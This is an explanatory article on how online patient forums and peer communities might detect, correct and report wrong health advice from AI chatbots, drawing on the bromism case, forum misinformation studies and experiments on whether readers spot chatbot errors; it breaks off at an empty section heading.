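# Online peer communities as informal oversight of AI advice failures

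## What would it mean for online communities to oversee AI advice?

Online peer communities are groups whose members share a condition, an experience or an interest and advise one another, often without professional moderators. They include patient forums, Facebook support groups and subreddits (Reddit's topic boards). Some members now share answers they got from AI chatbots such as ChatGPT. Other members may notice that an answer is wrong, tell the person who received it, or alert the company that built the chatbot. This checking is informal oversight because the members have no formal duty or power to supervise the chatbot. The stakes are clearest in health, where acting on a wrong answer can put someone in hospital.

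*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes one such patient. A 60-year-old man with no psychiatric history came to an emergency department saying that his neighbour was poisoning him. He had read about the harms of table salt, which is sodium chloride, and was surprised that everything he could find concerned the sodium. Having studied nutrition at college, he decided to experiment on himself by cutting out the chloride. After consulting ChatGPT, he bought sodium bromide online and used it in place of salt for three months. Bromide was a common ingredient of over-the-counter sedatives a century ago, and too much of it causes bromism, a poisoning that can look like mental illness. Within a day of admission the man was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital placed him under an involuntary psychiatric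 hold. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He stayed for three weeks and recovered.

Retellings of the case tend to overstate how certain ChatGPT's role is. The man mentioned the chatbot only once his mind had cleared, and his doctors never saw the conversation. They could only infer from the dates that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0. He remembered reading that bromide can replace chloride, but the doctors thought the answer had probably concerned another purpose, such as cleaning. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 what could replace chloride, the reply included bromide and noted that context matters, but contained no specific health warning or question about why they wanted to know. This evidence doesn't establish that ChatGPT recommended eating bromide. The exchange may still have been an AI advice failure, a term that covers any answer that is false,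 misleading, dangerously incomplete or wrongly reassuring for the person who asked. A list of chloride substitutes that omits their toxicity might be adequate for a chemist but is dangerously incomplete for a man planning his meals.

*The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) starts from the missing record of what a chatbot told its user. The paper points out that older kinds of health guidance leave traces when they go wrong: a clinician's advice goes into a chart, a harmful drug generates an adverse-event report, and a misleading advertisement stays in public view, where a regulator can act on it. A chatbot's advice rarely leaves a comparable trace. Only the company that runs the model can see the exchange, and AI companies give outside researchers no way to collect such exchanges for study. The user often does not know that anything went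 wrong, because a mistaken answer reads as fluently as a correct one. Someone whom a chatbot wrongly reassures about a symptom may get a late diagnosis months afterwards and never connect it to the chatbot's advice. DeVerna and colleagues expect such harms to surface least among people who are already poorly served, since they get less follow-up care and have fewer ways to complain.

DeVerna and colleagues argue this from cases and analogies, and give no estimate of how often chatbots harm anyone. They also overstate one point when they write that no record exists outside the platform. A user can copy an answer or take a screenshot and show it to other people, though presumably most never do. Posting an answer to a forum partly removes both of the obstacles they describe, because others can then read the exchange, and one of them may know enough to warn of an error that was hard to notice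 in fluent prose. The remedies that DeVerna and colleagues propose depend mostly on platforms and lawmakers, and include a right for users to retrieve their own health conversations.

Many conversations could go wrong in this way. Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam (2026), in *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health*, surveyed 3,488 US adults for the Pew Research Center in June 2026 and found that 34% use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes. A quarter of all adults use them to work out what is causing symptoms, and 15% to help decide whether to see a doctor. OpenAI's *AI as a Healthcare Ally* (2026) reported in January that one in four of ChatGPT's more than 800 million regular users worldwide asks about healthcare each week. By July, the company's figure had passed 300 million people a week, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家 in *OpenAI上线ChatGPT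 Health* (2026).

Only 5% of the chatbot health users in the survey by Kikuchi and colleagues called the information not too helpful or not at all helpful. The answers may be mostly good, or people may be unable to tell when they are bad, as DeVerna and colleagues would predict. A question about helpfulness cannot distinguish between these explanations, because people who don't notice that an answer is wrong will find it as helpful as a right one.

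### Detection, correction and escalation

"Catching" a bad answer can mean several things, and a community may manage one of them without the others.

Detection happens when someone recognises that an AI answer is wrong or harmful, even if that person didn't ask the question and says nothing about it. For example, a nurse who notices a harmful answer in a forum thread and scrolls on without commenting has detected a failure.

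Correction happens when the person who received the wrong answer learns that it is wrong in time to act differently. How soon they need to know depends on the advice. A forum reply that takes a day is soon enough for someone considering a new supplement, but too late for someone who was told by a chatbot that their crushing chest pain is indigestion.

Escalation happens when a detected failure reaches someone able to change the AI system, such as its developer or a regulator. It protects people who ask the same question later, but it may not help those who already relied on the old answer, because a company can repair a model without telling them.

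In the bromide case, doctors detected the problem only after the man had been poisoned. They suspected bromide because of odd laboratory results and a call to poison control, and learned about ChatGPT later. Correction came too late. A warning during the preceding three months would have spared him, but the case report mentions nobody who gave him one. Escalation was unusual in that it went through a medical journal and then the press. When a reporter asked OpenAI about the case, a spokesperson pointed to the company's terms, under which its services are not intended for diagnosing or treating any health condition, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*. It is doubtful that this counts as escalation, because a press office cannot change how a model answers questions.

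If the man had described his plan on a nutrition forum during the first week, anyone with some background in chemistry or pharmacy could have told him to stop. The public thread would also have preserved what ChatGPT told him, though OpenAI might still not have heard about it.

### Everyday algorithm auditing

The idea that ordinary users can find faults that professionals miss is older than chatbots. Shen, DeVos and colleagues (2021) named the practice in *Everyday Algorithm Auditing*. In this field, an audit is a test of whether an automated system behaves harmfully. Experts plan and run formal audits, in which they inspect the code, send the system repeated queries, or set up fake accounts to see how it treats different kinds of user. Everyday auditing starts when someone notices something odd during normal use and other people join in to work out what is happening.

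Their best-known example is Twitter's former image-cropping tool. Researcher Colin Madland posted an image of himself and a Black colleague whose face Zoom had failed to recognise, and Twitter's preview cropped the colleague out. After Madland posted about that too, other users tested the tool on their own pictures, building on each other's results and offering both supporting and opposing evidence. Twitter said it had tested the tool for bias before using it. Shen and colleagues divide such audits into four phases: someone initiates the audit, users raise awareness of the problem, they form and test hypotheses, and ideally someone fixes the problem, though many audits stop before this last phase.

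Shen and colleagues give several reasons why a company's own tests can miss problems that strangers on the internet find. Some behaviour appears, or looks harmful, only in a particular social setting that testers cannot easily recreate. People also use systems in ways that nobody planned for. And testers may lack the background to know where to look. One product team spent months removing gender and racial bias from image-captioning software, and learned only after release that it was labelling mosques and synagogues as churches.

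The same applies to health advice. A team testing a chatbot will write questions about chest pain and drug doses, but it is much less likely to write one from the point of view of a man who has concluded that the chloride in salt is the dangerous part. Patients ask such questions all the time, without trying to test the chatbot.

There is some direct evidence that non-experts are good at spotting harmful algorithmic behaviour when asked. In *Toward User-Driven Algorithm Auditing*, DeVos, Dhabalia and colleagues (2022) interviewed 23 people while they searched Google Images for signs of bias, then had them keep a diary of harmful algorithmic behaviour for 14 days. The participants filed 160 reports with supporting evidence, about seven each. Their own experience of bias heavily influenced what they looked for and how they interpreted it. DeVos and colleagues also brought participants together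 to discuss some of the cases, and found this collective sensemaking, in which people compare accounts to interpret an unclear situation, invaluable. However, the participants had signed up for a study of harmful bias, knew what they were looking for and received five dollars a report, up to thirty dollars. The study is therefore good evidence that people can find such problems, but it provides little evidence of how often they notice or report them unprompted.

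Advice from a chatbot is also harder to audit than a cropped photograph. Everyone on Twitter could see the crop, and anyone could repeat the test in a minute with another picture. A chatbot's answer is private until the user shares it, and even then most readers may lack the knowledge to spot an error. Repeating the test is unreliable too, because answers vary with the wording of the question and what the user typed earlier. This is why Eichenberger and colleagues could produce a similar answer about bromide but not recover the original.

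### From a wrong answer to a report

A peer community can help both the person who asked and the people who will ask later only if the user posts the AI's answer, a peer challenges it, and someone then sends the company a usable report. Each step depends on the one before it.

Posting is the least understood link, and there is reason to think it is weak. Users who trust an answer have little reason to ask strangers about it, and regular users tend to be trusting. In a May 2026 poll by KFF (2026), a US health policy organisation, 69% of those who use AI for health at least monthly were confident that they could tell true from false in what it gave them. YouGov polling found that only 2% of Americans turn first to online forums or communities for health information, compared with 8% who turn first to AI tools. The people who consult chatbots are also not always the people who spend time in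 online groups. KFF found that adults under 30 and those on lower incomes lean more towards social media for health advice, while AI use is more common among people with higher incomes or more education. However, 36% of those who use social media for health said a major reason was to learn from people with the same condition or similar experiences, which is the motive that would lead someone to ask a group about a chatbot's answer. None of these surveys measured how many people post chatbot answers to a group.

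For a challenge to work, someone who knows better must read the post, reply, and convince the person who asked before they act. For a report, an engineer trying to reproduce the fault will want the question, the full answer, the date and the model version. The doctors in the bromide case had none of these for certain. The reporter also needs somewhere to send the report. Companies and independent bodies run channels for this, but a forum member may not know of them.

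An example with invented rates shows how the links combine. Suppose that 10,000 people receive the same wrong answer and 2% of them, or 200, post it to a community. Peers challenge 15% of the posts, or 30, and someone reports 10% of those challenges, or three, to the company. Even if every challenge convinces the person who posted, and does so in time, only 30 of the 10,000 people, or 0.3%, get a correction.

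The company's position is very different because it needs only one report. The chance that any one person's case leads to a report is 0.02 × 0.15 × 0.10, or 0.0003, so the chance that it does not is 0.9997. If the cases are independent, the chance that none of the 10,000 leads to a report is 0.9997 to the power of 10,000, or about 5%. The chance of at least one report is therefore about 95%.

With the same rates and fewer people, the picture changes quickly:

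| People given the wrong answer | Expected posts | Expected corrections | Expected reports | Chance of at least one challenge | Chance of at least one report |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 200 | 30 | 3 | over 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 20 | 3 | 0.3 | 95% | 26% |
| 100 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.03 | 26% | 3% |

A community can therefore be good at detecting common failures while correcting very few of the individual wrong answers. The share of people who get a correction is 0.3% in every row, because it does not depend on how many others received the same answer. The chance that somebody notices the failure and that the company hears about it grows with the number of people affected. When only 100 people get the wrong answer, because the question is unusual or the condition is rare, the company will almost certainly not hear about it.

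The effect of a repair also depends on which step in the chain it improves. If half of all challenges led to a report instead of a tenth, the chance of at least one report in the bottom row would rise from 3% to about 14%, but no more people would get a correction. If peers challenged every post, corrections would still reach only 2% of people, because peers cannot correct answers that nobody posts. The example leaves out people who read a thread without posting. If five silent readers with the same wrong answer saw each challenge, 180 people would learn of the error instead of 30, which is still under 2%.

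The 95% figure is fragile because it assumes that the 10,000 people's outcomes are independent, so that one person's failure to find a knowledgeable peer has no bearing on anyone else's. In real communities, members read the same threads, trust the same veterans and share the same gaps in knowledge. In an extreme case with the same average rates, suppose there is a 15% chance that the community understands the subject and members challenge all 200 posts of the dangerous answer, and an 85% chance that it does not and they challenge none. The expected number of corrections is still 30 and the expected number of reports is still three, but the chance that the company receives any report falls from 95% to about 15%.

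Dependence can also help a group gather evidence about a fault that someone has already noticed. After Madland posted his cropped photograph, other people looked for the same fault and added their own observations. But dependence cannot help a group discover a fault that none of its members can see.

Users also may not all receive the same wrong answer. If a chatbot words its mistake differently for each user, three reports of the same mistake may look unrelated, and a company that reads them one at a time could dismiss them all.

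The rates could also be higher than the invented ones, and they could vary between communities. In a close-knit group for a rare disease, members might routinely show each other what a chatbot told them. If 30% posted the answer, peers challenged half of the posts and someone again reported a tenth of the challenges, then with only 100 people affected, 15 would get a correction and the chance of at least one report would be about 78%. Those figures are invented too, but they illustrate how much depends on what a group's members know and whether they habitually check one another.

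## How do patient communities produce knowledge and correct errors?

How often a community catches a wrong answer depends on what its members know and how readily they challenge one another. Researchers were studying both in patient forums long before ChatGPT. They estimated that anywhere from 0.2% to about a third of messages contain errors, and their estimates of how often someone corrects those errors also vary widely.

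### What patients know

Most members of these groups have no clinical training, but they have experiential expertise, the knowledge that comes from living with a condition. In *Managing the Personal Side of Health*, Hartzler and Pratt (2011) measured how this expertise differs from what clinicians offer. They sorted 735 threads and book sections of breast cancer advice by topic, drawing on patients (three message boards and two books by survivors) and clinicians (an ask-the-doctor board and a popular guide). On the ask-the-doctor board, 96% of the threads were mainly medical and 2% were mainly about personal life, such as work, family and the home. Across the three patient boards, 46% were mainly medical, 35% were mainly personal, and the rest mixed the two.

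Patients also gave advice differently from professionals. About 41% of the recommendations on the patients' boards were stories about what the writer had done or felt, while the professionals on the ask-the-doctor board told no such stories. One patient choosing between removing the whole breast and removing only the tumour said it had helped to see other women's photographs from after their surgery. Even when a patient's book and the clinician's guide both included a checklist for choosing a doctor, only the patient's version covered availability and ways to pay.

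Hartzler and Pratt conclude that experienced patients know things that clinicians often don't, and so are not simply amateur doctors with less detailed knowledge. This suggests that a patient group is well placed to notice when advice would fail in daily life, but less well placed to judge a claim about how two drugs interact. Even so, a third of the threads on the patient boards were about understanding biomedical matters such as test results and side effects.

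Some of this knowledge exists nowhere else. *Experiential knowledge and peer support in type 1 diabetes*, an interview study of endurance runners, describes people who set up an association because they could find no information on running long distances with the disease. They compared how they each adjusted insulin and food, so that others could try what one runner had learned by trial and error.

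Members may also have less experience in common than they assume. *Exploring the Experiences and Perspectives of Insulin Therapy in Type 2 Diabetes* examined replies to threads about insulin that people with type 2 diabetes started on two British forums. People with type 1 wrote 52% of the replies on one forum and 16% on the other. Type 1 is a different disease, so someone who has it may know a great deal about injecting insulin and still misjudge what a person with type 2 needs.

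### Working out what an experience means

One person's experience may not apply to another, so members of patient communities have to interpret experiences together. Mamykina, Nakikj and Elhadad (2015) studied this process in *Collective Sensemaking in Online Health Forums*. They interviewed nine members of TuDiabetes, a diabetes forum with more than 30,000 English-speaking members, and analysed 30 of its most popular discussions. In *A Park or A Highway*, Nakikj and Mamykina (2017) reanalysed the interviews together with material from two more studies, for a total of 25 participants.

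Some participants valued disagreement. A community manager said other people's perspectives gave them a point of reference for their own decision. Another member had never gone to the forum for information about insulin pumps, but read so many accounts from pump users that they gained the courage to look into one. Others preferred people who already thought as they did, and one admitted giving great weight to the views of anyone they knew personally. Two readers can therefore draw different conclusions from the same thread, and both may miss the medically correct reply.

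Newcomers have the hardest time judging advice. One participant said that someone new to diabetes is "open to every advice" and cannot see which members often give bad advice. Several participants wanted the forum to identify trusted members. Others disliked the idea, including a moderator who joked that prominent members would end up with "virtual antlers" and take over the herd. Visible rankings would help newcomers choose between conflicting replies, but they could also discourage less confident members from correcting a veteran who is wrong. The participants were mostly experienced regulars, and more than half had lived with diabetes for over 20 years, so the evidence about newcomers' difficulties comes mainly from other people's memories of being new.

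### Safeguards in everyday threads

*‘Online boundary-work’* (Kjærulff, Nexø and colleagues, 2024) gives the most detailed account of how members check advice. One of the researchers spent six months in 2021 observing two Danish Facebook groups, one for type 1 and one for type 2 diabetes, with more than 10,000 members between them. The team then analysed 300 posts and 7,797 comments. They looked at how members decided what advice to accept, and chose not to judge whether it was medically correct.

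Members often prefaced advice by saying it was only their own experience. Some urged others to state their medication and diet too, so that readers could tell whether the advice might suit them. When people left out the preface, others sometimes objected. One member told a poster not to take metformin, a common diabetes drug, saying it causes stomach aches and diarrhoea. Another replied that people respond differently to it and that a bad experience was no reason to advise others against it.

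A rebuttal like this leaves the original advice in place. In the type 1 group, a member with very high blood glucose asked for help after switching to a new insulin, and several people answered with the number of units they would inject. One member explained that the right dose differs from person to person, so nobody else's figure would apply. People kept posting doses anyway. Someone who stopped reading at the first number might have copied it without seeing the warning.

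Likes can make an important reply stand out. One member described a painful, swollen and discoloured foot they had been treating with foot baths. Others told them to call emergency care, and each of these comments received six to nine likes. A member who had lost a toe to an infection warned that foot baths could make it worse. The poster later wrote that they had seen professionals and received medication, a rare documented case of a correction that arrived in time. But likes measure agreement, and people can agree on a mistake. The same is true of Reddit, where votes move posts up or down the page, as Treadgold, Coulson and colleagues (2025) note in *Quality and Misinformation About Health Conditions in Online Peer Support Groups*.

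When a post names a source, readers can check the advice against it. When a member asked whether to keep an opened insulin pen in the refrigerator, another said no and linked to a page from the national health authorities. In another thread, members used links to question a nurse's advice to eat bread before bed, which they thought would not help with high morning glucose. But *Empowerment of patients in online discussions about medicine use* found that the source of the information in posts was generally unclear, and that only a few posts mentioned a website, a scientific article or a professional's advice. Most of the information was harmless, and members often referred people with medical questions to a professional.

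Even advice from a genuine source can mislead when someone applies it to the wrong situation. A Danish member reported a blood ketone level above 4, which can be life-threatening. Another member passed on what clinicians had once told them, to eat and take extra insulin but be careful above 3. Several members replied that they would never try to treat such a level themselves and that the poster should call the clinic at once. They recognised that the clinicians' advice did not fit this case, without needing to show that it was false. A reader would need to do the same if a chatbot gave a reasonable answer to a slightly different question.

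These checks all depend on who happens to be reading, but moderation makes some people responsible for looking. *Successful Moderation in Online Patient Communities* (Skousen, Safadi and colleagues, 2020) examines Mayo Clinic Connect, a forum run by the US hospital group, which then had 93,000 registered members and around 10,000 posts a month. A director and five staff could not read everything, so they recruited active members as volunteer "mentors" and trained them with written guides, one-to-one coaching and regular calls. Mentors welcome new members, suggest questions to ask a doctor and search Google Scholar for relevant research. Staff deal with breaches of the rules, and one of them said they step in when a member tells others to give up conventional medicines for homeopathy or herbs. The study drew mainly on interviews and did not measure the accuracy of posts, so it does not show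 how many errors this arrangement prevents.

### Patients who ran their own study

Comparing stories is a poor way to find out whether a drug works, because people get better or worse for many reasons. *Could digital patient communities be the launch pad for patient-centric trial design?* describes a case in which patients collected data systematically instead. A small trial had suggested that lithium might halt amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease that destroys the nerves controlling the muscles. The trial compared 16 patients who took both lithium and riluzole, an existing ALS drug, with 28 who took riluzole alone. Patients quickly got lithium from their own doctors, and within six months 160 of them had gathered online and were tracking their disease progression, blood lithium levels and side effects. PatientsLikeMe, a website where patients record and compare health data,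 analysed the results and found that lithium had no effect. Several clinical trials later confirmed this.

The design was weaker than that of a clinical trial. Patients chose whether to take lithium, so those who took it may have differed from those who did not, and they all knew what they were taking. *Lithium in patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (LiCALS)* (2013) describes a British trial that avoided both problems. Ten centres randomly assigned patients to lithium or a matching placebo for 18 months, and neither the patients nor the staff who assessed them knew who was taking which. The main measure was survival, which leaves little room for wishful reporting. To their credit, the patients found no benefit in their own study, even though hope would probably have pushed the results towards one.

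A later analysis of three trials with 518 patients qualified this finding. According to *Role of the UNC13 family in human diseases*, it found that lithium might help people with a particular form of the UNC13A gene, whose survival rose from 40% to about 70%. These people made up less than a fifth of the participants, and *Meta-analysis of pharmacogenetic interactions in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis clinical trials* describes the genetic analyses as post hoc, so the result needs confirming in a new trial. Patients who recorded their symptoms and blood levels but not their genes could not have discovered this effect.

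Pooling information can also damage research. Some ALS patients in randomised trials compared their side effects online to work out who was getting the real drug, which undermines the blinding that makes such trials trustworthy.

### How often members are wrong, and how often others correct them

The most encouraging figures come from a breast cancer mailing list. *Accuracy and self correction of information received from an internet breast cancer list* (Esquivel, Meric-Bernstam and Bernstam, 2006) examined all 4,600 messages that members posted between 1 January and 23 April 2005. A general practitioner read them and picked out 32 statements that might be false or misleading. An internist and a breast cancer surgeon checked these against the medical literature, and all three reviewers agreed that ten were false or misleading, or 0.22% of messages. Other members corrected seven of the ten,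 on average after 4 hours and 33 minutes, and the slowest correction took just over nine hours.

No professional supervised the list. In *Some background on the list*, a published response to the study, Lynch (2006) wrote that the list's only control was a daily limit on the number of messages. Unlike many forums, the list emailed every message to all of its roughly 500 members, so an error had a large audience within hours. The people who made or corrected errors were among the most active members in the list's history, and three of them did both.

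Ten errors are too few for a precise estimate of the share that members correct. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 35% to 93%. Three of the seven corrections came from one person and were about drug expiry. Esquivel and colleagues say that most of the false statements were unlikely to cause harm, so the study is weak evidence of how members would handle a dangerous one. Dhatariya (2006), in *Policing of information from internet breast cancer list*, objected that breast cancer is common and gets a great deal of attention, whereas in his experience as a hormone specialist, which he described as anecdotal, a vast amount of ignorance remained about rarer conditions.

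Bizzotto, Schulz and de Bruijn (2023), in *The “Loci” of Misinformation and Its Correction*, studied two Italian Facebook groups, one led by peers and the other by experts. They randomly chose two threads a month from each group over three years. Two psychologists coded 1,534 posts and comments and found misinformation in 401 (26.1%). Of the 144 threads, 113 contained misinformation, and in 84 of those nobody corrected it.

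| Community | Messages judged wrong | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer mailing list | 10 of 4,600 (0.2%) | 7 of 10 statements (70%) |
| Italian group led by peers | 224 of 692 (32%) | 10 of 60 threads (17%) |
| Italian group led by experts | 177 of 842 (21%) | 19 of 53 threads (36%) |

The expert-led group did better on both measures, but with only one group of each kind, the difference could be due to the members rather than the leadership. About a quarter of moderators' messages contained misinformation, much the same as for ordinary members. Moderators corrected others more often, in 18% of their messages compared with 5% for ordinary members. But ordinary members made 72 of the 83 corrections because there were far more of them.

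Misinformation was more common where it could do more harm. It appeared in 9% of comments offering emotional support, but in 57% of comments that stated facts, 60% of messages about complementary and alternative medicine, and 46% of messages that mentioned stopping treatment.

Where an error appeared in a thread also mattered. When the opening post rested on a false assumption, such as that antidepressants do not work for the writer and only a natural remedy will do, someone corrected it in 9 of 28 threads in the peer-led group and 11 of 17 in the expert-led one. Subtracting these from the totals shows that when the opening post was sound, someone corrected a later comment in 1 of 32 threads in the peer-led group and 8 of 36 in the expert-led one. This could mean that a member who pastes a wrong chatbot answer into a reply is much less likely to be corrected than one who opens a thread with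 it. However, Bizzotto and colleagues coded only first-level comments, so they would have missed corrections posted directly under a mistaken comment, where people often put them.

### Why the estimates are so far apart

Much of the gap comes from what the researchers counted as an error. Esquivel and colleagues excluded anything that a member phrased as an opinion or a question, so even bad advice would not have counted if it began with "I believe". Bizzotto and colleagues used a broader definition. More than half of their 401 cases were what they call context misinformation, in which the writer lacks the knowledge or standing to make the claim. For example, a member might suggest that another has an anxiety disorder, which might well be true. Only 118 messages made claims that lacked scientific support. Counting only those lowers the error rate from 26.1% to 7.7%, close to the roughly 6%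 that an earlier study found on an epilepsy forum.

The results also depend on how researchers searched for errors. On the breast cancer list, one doctor did the first screening, so the results exclude any error he missed. The Italian study covered a small sample of threads from two groups, which had about 600 and 900 threads a month.

Deleting posts makes a group look more accurate than it was and worse at correcting itself. The mailing list's archive kept every message, but when a Facebook moderator removes a harmful comment, later researchers see neither the error nor any sign that someone dealt with it. Deletion also protects later readers, but it doesn't necessarily alert those who had already seen the comment.

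Treadgold and colleagues reviewed 14 articles on the quality of advice in peer groups and found that it also varied by condition. In heart failure groups, most information was low quality, and some members wrongly confirmed other people's diagnoses. Most advice about sickle cell disease was medically inaccurate, including advice about hydroxyurea, a drug used to treat it. Studies of endometriosis and glaucoma found little misinformation. *Health Advice from Internet Discussion Forums* (Cole, Watkins and Kleine, 2016) examined 25 threads from Reddit, Mumsnet and the British site Patient. Treadgold and colleagues report that these threads contained few inaccuracies about HIV, diabetes or chickenpox.

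The review found more evidence of bad information than of good, partly because five of the 14 articles covered only misinformation. Several articles described members correcting false claims or pointing others to reliable sources, but the review gives no overall rate for this.

These differences could greatly affect how many people a community corrects after a chatbot makes a mistake. Suppose 10,000 people receive the same wrong answer and 200 of them post it. If members challenged 17% of those posts, as a rough parallel to the peer-led Italian group, about 33 people would get a correction. At the breast cancer list's 70%, 140 would. Both rates come from errors that people made themselves, and members may treat a chatbot's errors differently.

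### Whether a peer's correction changes minds

A correction in a thread helps only if someone believes it. *If You Have a Reliable Source, Say Something* (Seo, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) tested this in three online experiments with 2,841 people in the United States. Participants saw imitation tweets with true and false news about COVID-19 and rated the accuracy of each claim from 1 to 7. Beneath the false stories, some saw a comment that corrected the claim and linked to a health organisation. The wording was the same whether the comment came from the organisation or from an ordinary user. A control group saw comments that did not correct the claims.

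In the first experiment, the control group gave the false stories an average rating of 2.79. The organisation's correction lowered this to 2.27, but the ordinary user's lowered it only to 2.58, a drop that could have been due to chance. In the second experiment, which used new stories, both corrections worked almost equally well. The average fell from 3.11 to 2.48 with the organisation's correction and to 2.55 with the user's. Both worked again in the third experiment, as did corrections that linked to a fact-checking website. A peer's correction can therefore reduce belief in a false claim, though the effect is modest and did not appear in every experiment.

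It is harder to say how much the link contributed, because every correction had one. The best clue is what participants said influenced them. In the second experiment, among those who relied mainly on the comments, half of those who saw an ordinary user's correction named the link as the most important part, while 68% of those who saw the organisation's correction named its author. A link may give an unknown peer some of the credibility that an organisation gets from its name. Seo and colleagues also summarise earlier experiments by Emily Vraga and Leticia Bode on Zika virus rumours, which found that corrections from other users could work if they included enough information about the source.

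Corrections may work less well for anxious people. In all three experiments, participants who worried more about their health found the false stories more believable. In the second, corrections worked for those with low anxiety but not clearly for the others, although there was little such difference in the third. This matters in patient groups because many people post there when something has frightened them.

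The participants were judging news stories from strangers, and most already doubted the false ones. Someone who has followed a chatbot's advice for a week has more reason to defend it, but they may also trust a fellow patient they have known for years far more than an unknown name on Twitter. The experiments measured belief immediately after the correction, while the forum studies recorded only that somebody had posted one. Neither followed the person who had received the bad advice to see whether they read the correction and changed what they did.

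### When a group keeps a harmful belief alive

Some communities reinforce errors instead of correcting them. Treadgold and colleagues describe research on groups that promote eating disorders, in which members present the disorder as normal and beauty as the final goal. That research found a moderate amount of misinformation, but the real amount may be greater because these groups use their own codes to reach particular audiences and much of what they post is hidden from the public.

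Members of such groups have plenty of expertise from experience, and they may give each other as much attention and encouragement as people on a cancer list, but they define success differently. In the diabetes groups, members wanted a safe glucose level, and a reading could settle an argument. When a Danish member accidentally injected 30 units of fast-acting insulin instead of long-acting, some replies were calm, but one person said the dose would kill them. The poster reported that their glucose had stayed at around 11 for a while, a member who had seen the figure agreed that they would probably be fine, and the level never fell below the normal range. The ALS patients also had a measure that could show them they were wrong. In a group that values thinness above health, losing weight looks like proof that the advice works, even as the person becomes more ill.

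The groups also differ in how they treat outsiders. The Danish members linked to health authorities and sent each other to doctors, and the breast cancer list let anyone join by email. Groups that use coded language keep away the people most likely to object, so members hear mainly agreement. Research on these groups describes what members post and does not test either explanation, but both fit the contrast with the communities that corrected themselves. Members of such a group would probably approve if a chatbot encouraged extreme dieting, and would be more likely to challenge one that urged them to seek treatment.

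## What happens when a member brings a chatbot's answer to a forum?

Unlike a member's mistake, a chatbot's usually comes in fluent prose surrounded by correct statements, and other members cannot judge it by its author's reputation. In experiments, readers have not reliably noticed such mistakes.

### Whether readers notice a wrong answer

In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) took 150 questions that people had asked doctors on HealthTap, an online medical service, and generated answers with GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. Four doctors rated the AI answers, and the team sorted these answers into high and low accuracy. In one experiment, 96 people each read ten questions and answers without knowing where the answers came from. They judged 95% of the high-accuracy AI answers valid, 87% of the low-accuracy ones and 81% of the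 doctors'. They were also about as willing to follow the low-accuracy answers as the doctors' (3.85 and 3.68 on a five-point scale).

This result is weaker than it sounds because "low accuracy" was a broad category. It included answers that three of the four doctors said were "maybe" accurate and the fourth said were accurate, so some were probably vague or incomplete rather than false. The participants were also imagining themselves as patients, and someone who actually had the symptom might have read more carefully.

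People do better when the error is blatant. In *But it sounded confident*, Denecke and Gabarron (2026) showed 115 people 15 short chatbot answers about chest pain, rashes, headaches, heartburn and fever in children. Five of the answers were deliberately wrong. For each wrong answer, 42% to 77% of participants disagreed that it was accurate, 11% to 36% agreed, and the rest were neutral. Participants most often rejected the claim that heartburn is never dangerous and can be ignored, and most often accepted an answer that attributed a headache with disturbed vision to probable eye strain or dehydration.

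Tone may have affected whether participants rejected a wrong answer. Three of the wrong answers sounded confident, and 58%, 71% and 77% of participants rejected them. The other two were tentative, and 42% rejected each. Five answers are too few to separate the effect of tone from that of medical content, but a hedged error gives readers less to disagree with. The study may also overstate how well people spot wrong answers. Participants read three answers about each problem in a fixed order, so they could compare a wrong answer with a right one, which someone with a single chatbot reply cannot do. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which answers were wrong without asking a clinician.

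Real users have a conversation with a chatbot instead of reading a finished answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, gave 1,298 people in the UK written medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what the patient should do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home. When given the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. People using the models did so in less than 35%, which was worse than the control group, and they were no better than the control group at choosing what to do.

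The transcripts suggest that participants filtered out very few of the models' wrong suggestions. The models mentioned an average of 2.2 possible conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were correct. Of the conditions that participants listed at the end, 39% were correct. If people could reliably tell good suggestions from bad ones, the second figure would be much higher. Some participants did steer a conversation away from a mistake. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones probably make fewer errors, but that would not in itself make users better at spotting the errors that remain.

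Bean and colleagues also read 30 conversations closely, and in 16 of them the user's first message left out relevant information. Two people described a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. When someone pastes only the chatbot's answer into a forum, other members cannot see which symptoms the question left out.

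Readers with training miss errors too. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) asked a mix of medical professionals, students and AI researchers to mark mistakes in chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. They then sent 834 passages to a second group of reviewers with medical expertise, mostly because the first readers had disagreed or because another AI model had flagged a possible error. In 70% of comparisons, the first reader had seen no error and the medical reviewer found one. That figure applies only to passages that had already raised some doubt. When two medical reviewers judged the same passage, they disagreed about one time in five, so their judgments are an imperfect standard too.

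A list of error types can help people spot mistakes in AI answers. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026), ten experts read AI answers to scholarly questions, and at most three mentioned any particular kind of fabrication unprompted. One noticed a false citation only because it got their own name wrong. When given a list of error types, five found made-up citation details. A forum could pin a similar list, although checking whether a reference exists is easier than checking whether a drug claim is true.

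People's own accounts suggest that they miss fluent errors because they often recognize fabrications by their poor quality. In a survey described in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had come across fabricated AI output, and more than half of these said they had recognized it by its poor quality. *Do No Harm?* (2026) offers at most weak support for this explanation. It found that the accuracy of 1,000 popular medical chatbots had little to do with their usage or their number of good or bad reviews. However, both kinds of review rose almost exactly in step with usage, so the counts mainly measured popularity and reveal little about what individual users noticed.

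### Telling who wrote an answer

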